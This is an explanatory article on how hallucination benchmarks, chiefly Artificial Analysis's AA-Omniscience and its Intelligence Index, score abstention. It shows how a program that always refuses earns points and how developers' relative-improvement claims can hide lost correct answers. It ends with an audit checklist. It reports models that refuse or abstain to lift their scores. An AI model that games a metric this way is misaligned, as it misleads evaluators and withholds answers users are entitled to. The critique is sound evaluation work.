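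By the arithmetic above, a program that always refuses would still have ranked 17th in March, because only 16 of more than 200 models and settings had a net score above zero. As a possible fix, the launch paper suggests deducting half a point for each wrong answer instead of a full one. The program would still score zero, but more models would rank above it. GPT-5, which had a net score of about −10 at launch, would have scored about +14 with the smaller penalty.

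Figures for a larger version of the model, MiniCPM5-2B, provide a check on the arithmetic. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports an accuracy of 8%, a hallucination rate of 22% and an attempt rate of 29%. The first two figures imply that the model answered about 20% of all questions wrongly, so it attempted about 28%, not counting partial answers. They also imply a net score of −12, which matches the published score. About seven in ten of the model's definite answers were wrong.

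MiniCPM5-1B doesn't have one of the three lowest hallucination rates on the November leaderboard, but this doesn't show that version 1.1 fixed the problem. Artificial Analysis may not have retested the model, since its *MiniCPM5-1B* page had no score for it on the latest overall index.

### Two unexplained zeros

The March page lists a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, both in reasoning mode. The next lowest rate is 25%. A true zero would mean that neither model gave a wrong answer to any of the 6,000 difficult questions.

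The launch figures for Claude 4.1 Opus make this very unlikely. Its accuracy of 36% and net score of 4.8 imply a hallucination rate of about 49%. With no wrong answers, its net score would have equalled its accuracy, and if that was still 36%, the model would have ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led in March with 33.

Neither Claude model has a row in the page's data for accuracy or hallucination rate. The software might have displayed missing values as zeros, but nothing on the page confirms this. Until someone finds the cause, readers should treat both figures as missing.

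### The composite index and its incentives

Artificial Analysis also combines nine evaluations into an overall score, the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, from October 2026, AA-Omniscience has a weight of 15%, split into 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate). Version 5.0.1 keeps these weights.

A program that always refuses has an accuracy of 0% and a non-hallucination rate of 100%, so it earns 5 of the index's 100 points. The Artificial Analysis methodology mentions no minimum accuracy or attempt rate for AA-Omniscience that would prevent this. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right also earns 5 points, all from accuracy. GPT-5's results from March would earn 4.96 points under these weights, slightly less than the program that always refuses.

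These points could decide a close comparison between small models. In May, MiniCPM5-1B scored 1.6 points higher overall than Qwen3.5 2B, which has twice as many parameters. At the current weight, MiniCPM5-1B's non-hallucination rate of 99% would add almost 5 points to its score. The May scores came from an earlier version of the index with different weights, so a reader would need those weights and Qwen's hallucination rate to tell whether refusals produced the lead.

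The incentive to guess also depends on how the model has done so far. If c is the share of questions answered correctly and w is the share answered wrongly, the two components together earn

10c + 5(1 − w/(1 − c)) points.

Suppose the model replaces an abstention with a guess that has a probability p of being right. For a small change, a correct guess adds points at a rate of 10 − 5w/(1 − c)², and a wrong one removes them at a rate of 5/(1 − c). The guess therefore pays if

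p × (10 − 5w/(1 − c)²) > (1 − p) × 5/(1 − c).

For a model that has answered nothing, this becomes 10p > 5(1 − p), so a guess improves the expected score if its chance of being right is above one third. The table gives the thresholds for other models.

| Correct so far | Wrong so far | A guess pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 59% | 5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 58% |
| 68% | 22% (Claude Fable 5.1) | practically never |

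The last row is strange because Fable gains practically nothing by correctly answering a question it had declined. The correct answer raises its accuracy but also its hallucination rate, and the two effects are about equal. Fable still gains by turning a wrong answer into a correct one.

A simple fix would be to give the whole 15% to the net score, with negative scores counting as zero. Always refusing would then earn nothing, and the threshold would be 50% for any model with a positive score. Weak models would all tie at zero, so they would need a different penalty or a scale that includes negative scores.

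Two of the company's other evaluations already avoid the problem by requiring a complete answer. On MLCR-AA, which asks about long medical records, a response passes only if most of the judges find that it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, gives credit for a task only if the work meets every listed requirement and contains no serious hallucination. A model that refuses everything should score zero on both.

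### Figures that developers publish

Developers often publish their own hallucination results in a system card, the report released with a new model. The same arithmetic applies, but readers may have fewer figures. OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucinations is a useful standard because it gives the shares of correct and wrong answers for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and the rest are abstentions.

Relative improvements need particular care. Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives 45% fewer wrong answers than the old one.

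| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 67% | 0 |
| New model | 25% | 22% | 53% | 29% | 3 |

The announcement is true, and the hallucination rate has fallen by more than half. But the new model also gives 37.5% fewer correct answers, so it is only slightly better than the old model would be if it refused more questions at random. Readers can see this from the three shares but not from the announcement.

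A comparison also means little if only the new model could search the web, or if only its prompt encouraged abstention. To show that the model itself has improved, a developer should run both models under the same conditions.

An audit should also check scores that adjust for length. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies in health conversations, can reward saying very little, though it isn't a hallucination benchmark. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, OpenAI's headline score drops by 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters a reply has above 2,000 and rises by the same amount for every 500 below. Applied literally, this rule would give a reply of a few characters almost 12 points even if it met none of the doctors' criteria. The adjustment discourages padding, but the adjusted score should be published with the score that an empty or one-line reply would get.

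### A checklist for any published figure

1. Find the denominator. It may be all questions, attempted questions, responses that weren't correct, summaries or individual claims.
2. Recover the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions. If the published figures aren't enough, ask for the missing one.
3. Calculate what a program that always refuses would score.
4. Check that the figures agree with each other, and treat a zero without supporting data as missing.
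5. Find the penalty for a wrong answer and check whether the prompt mentioned it.
6. Check whether the model could use search, documents or other tools.
7. Note the exact model and setting, the benchmark version, the grader and the date.
8. Compare the lead with the margin of error.
9. Look up any figure from a news report in the original results.
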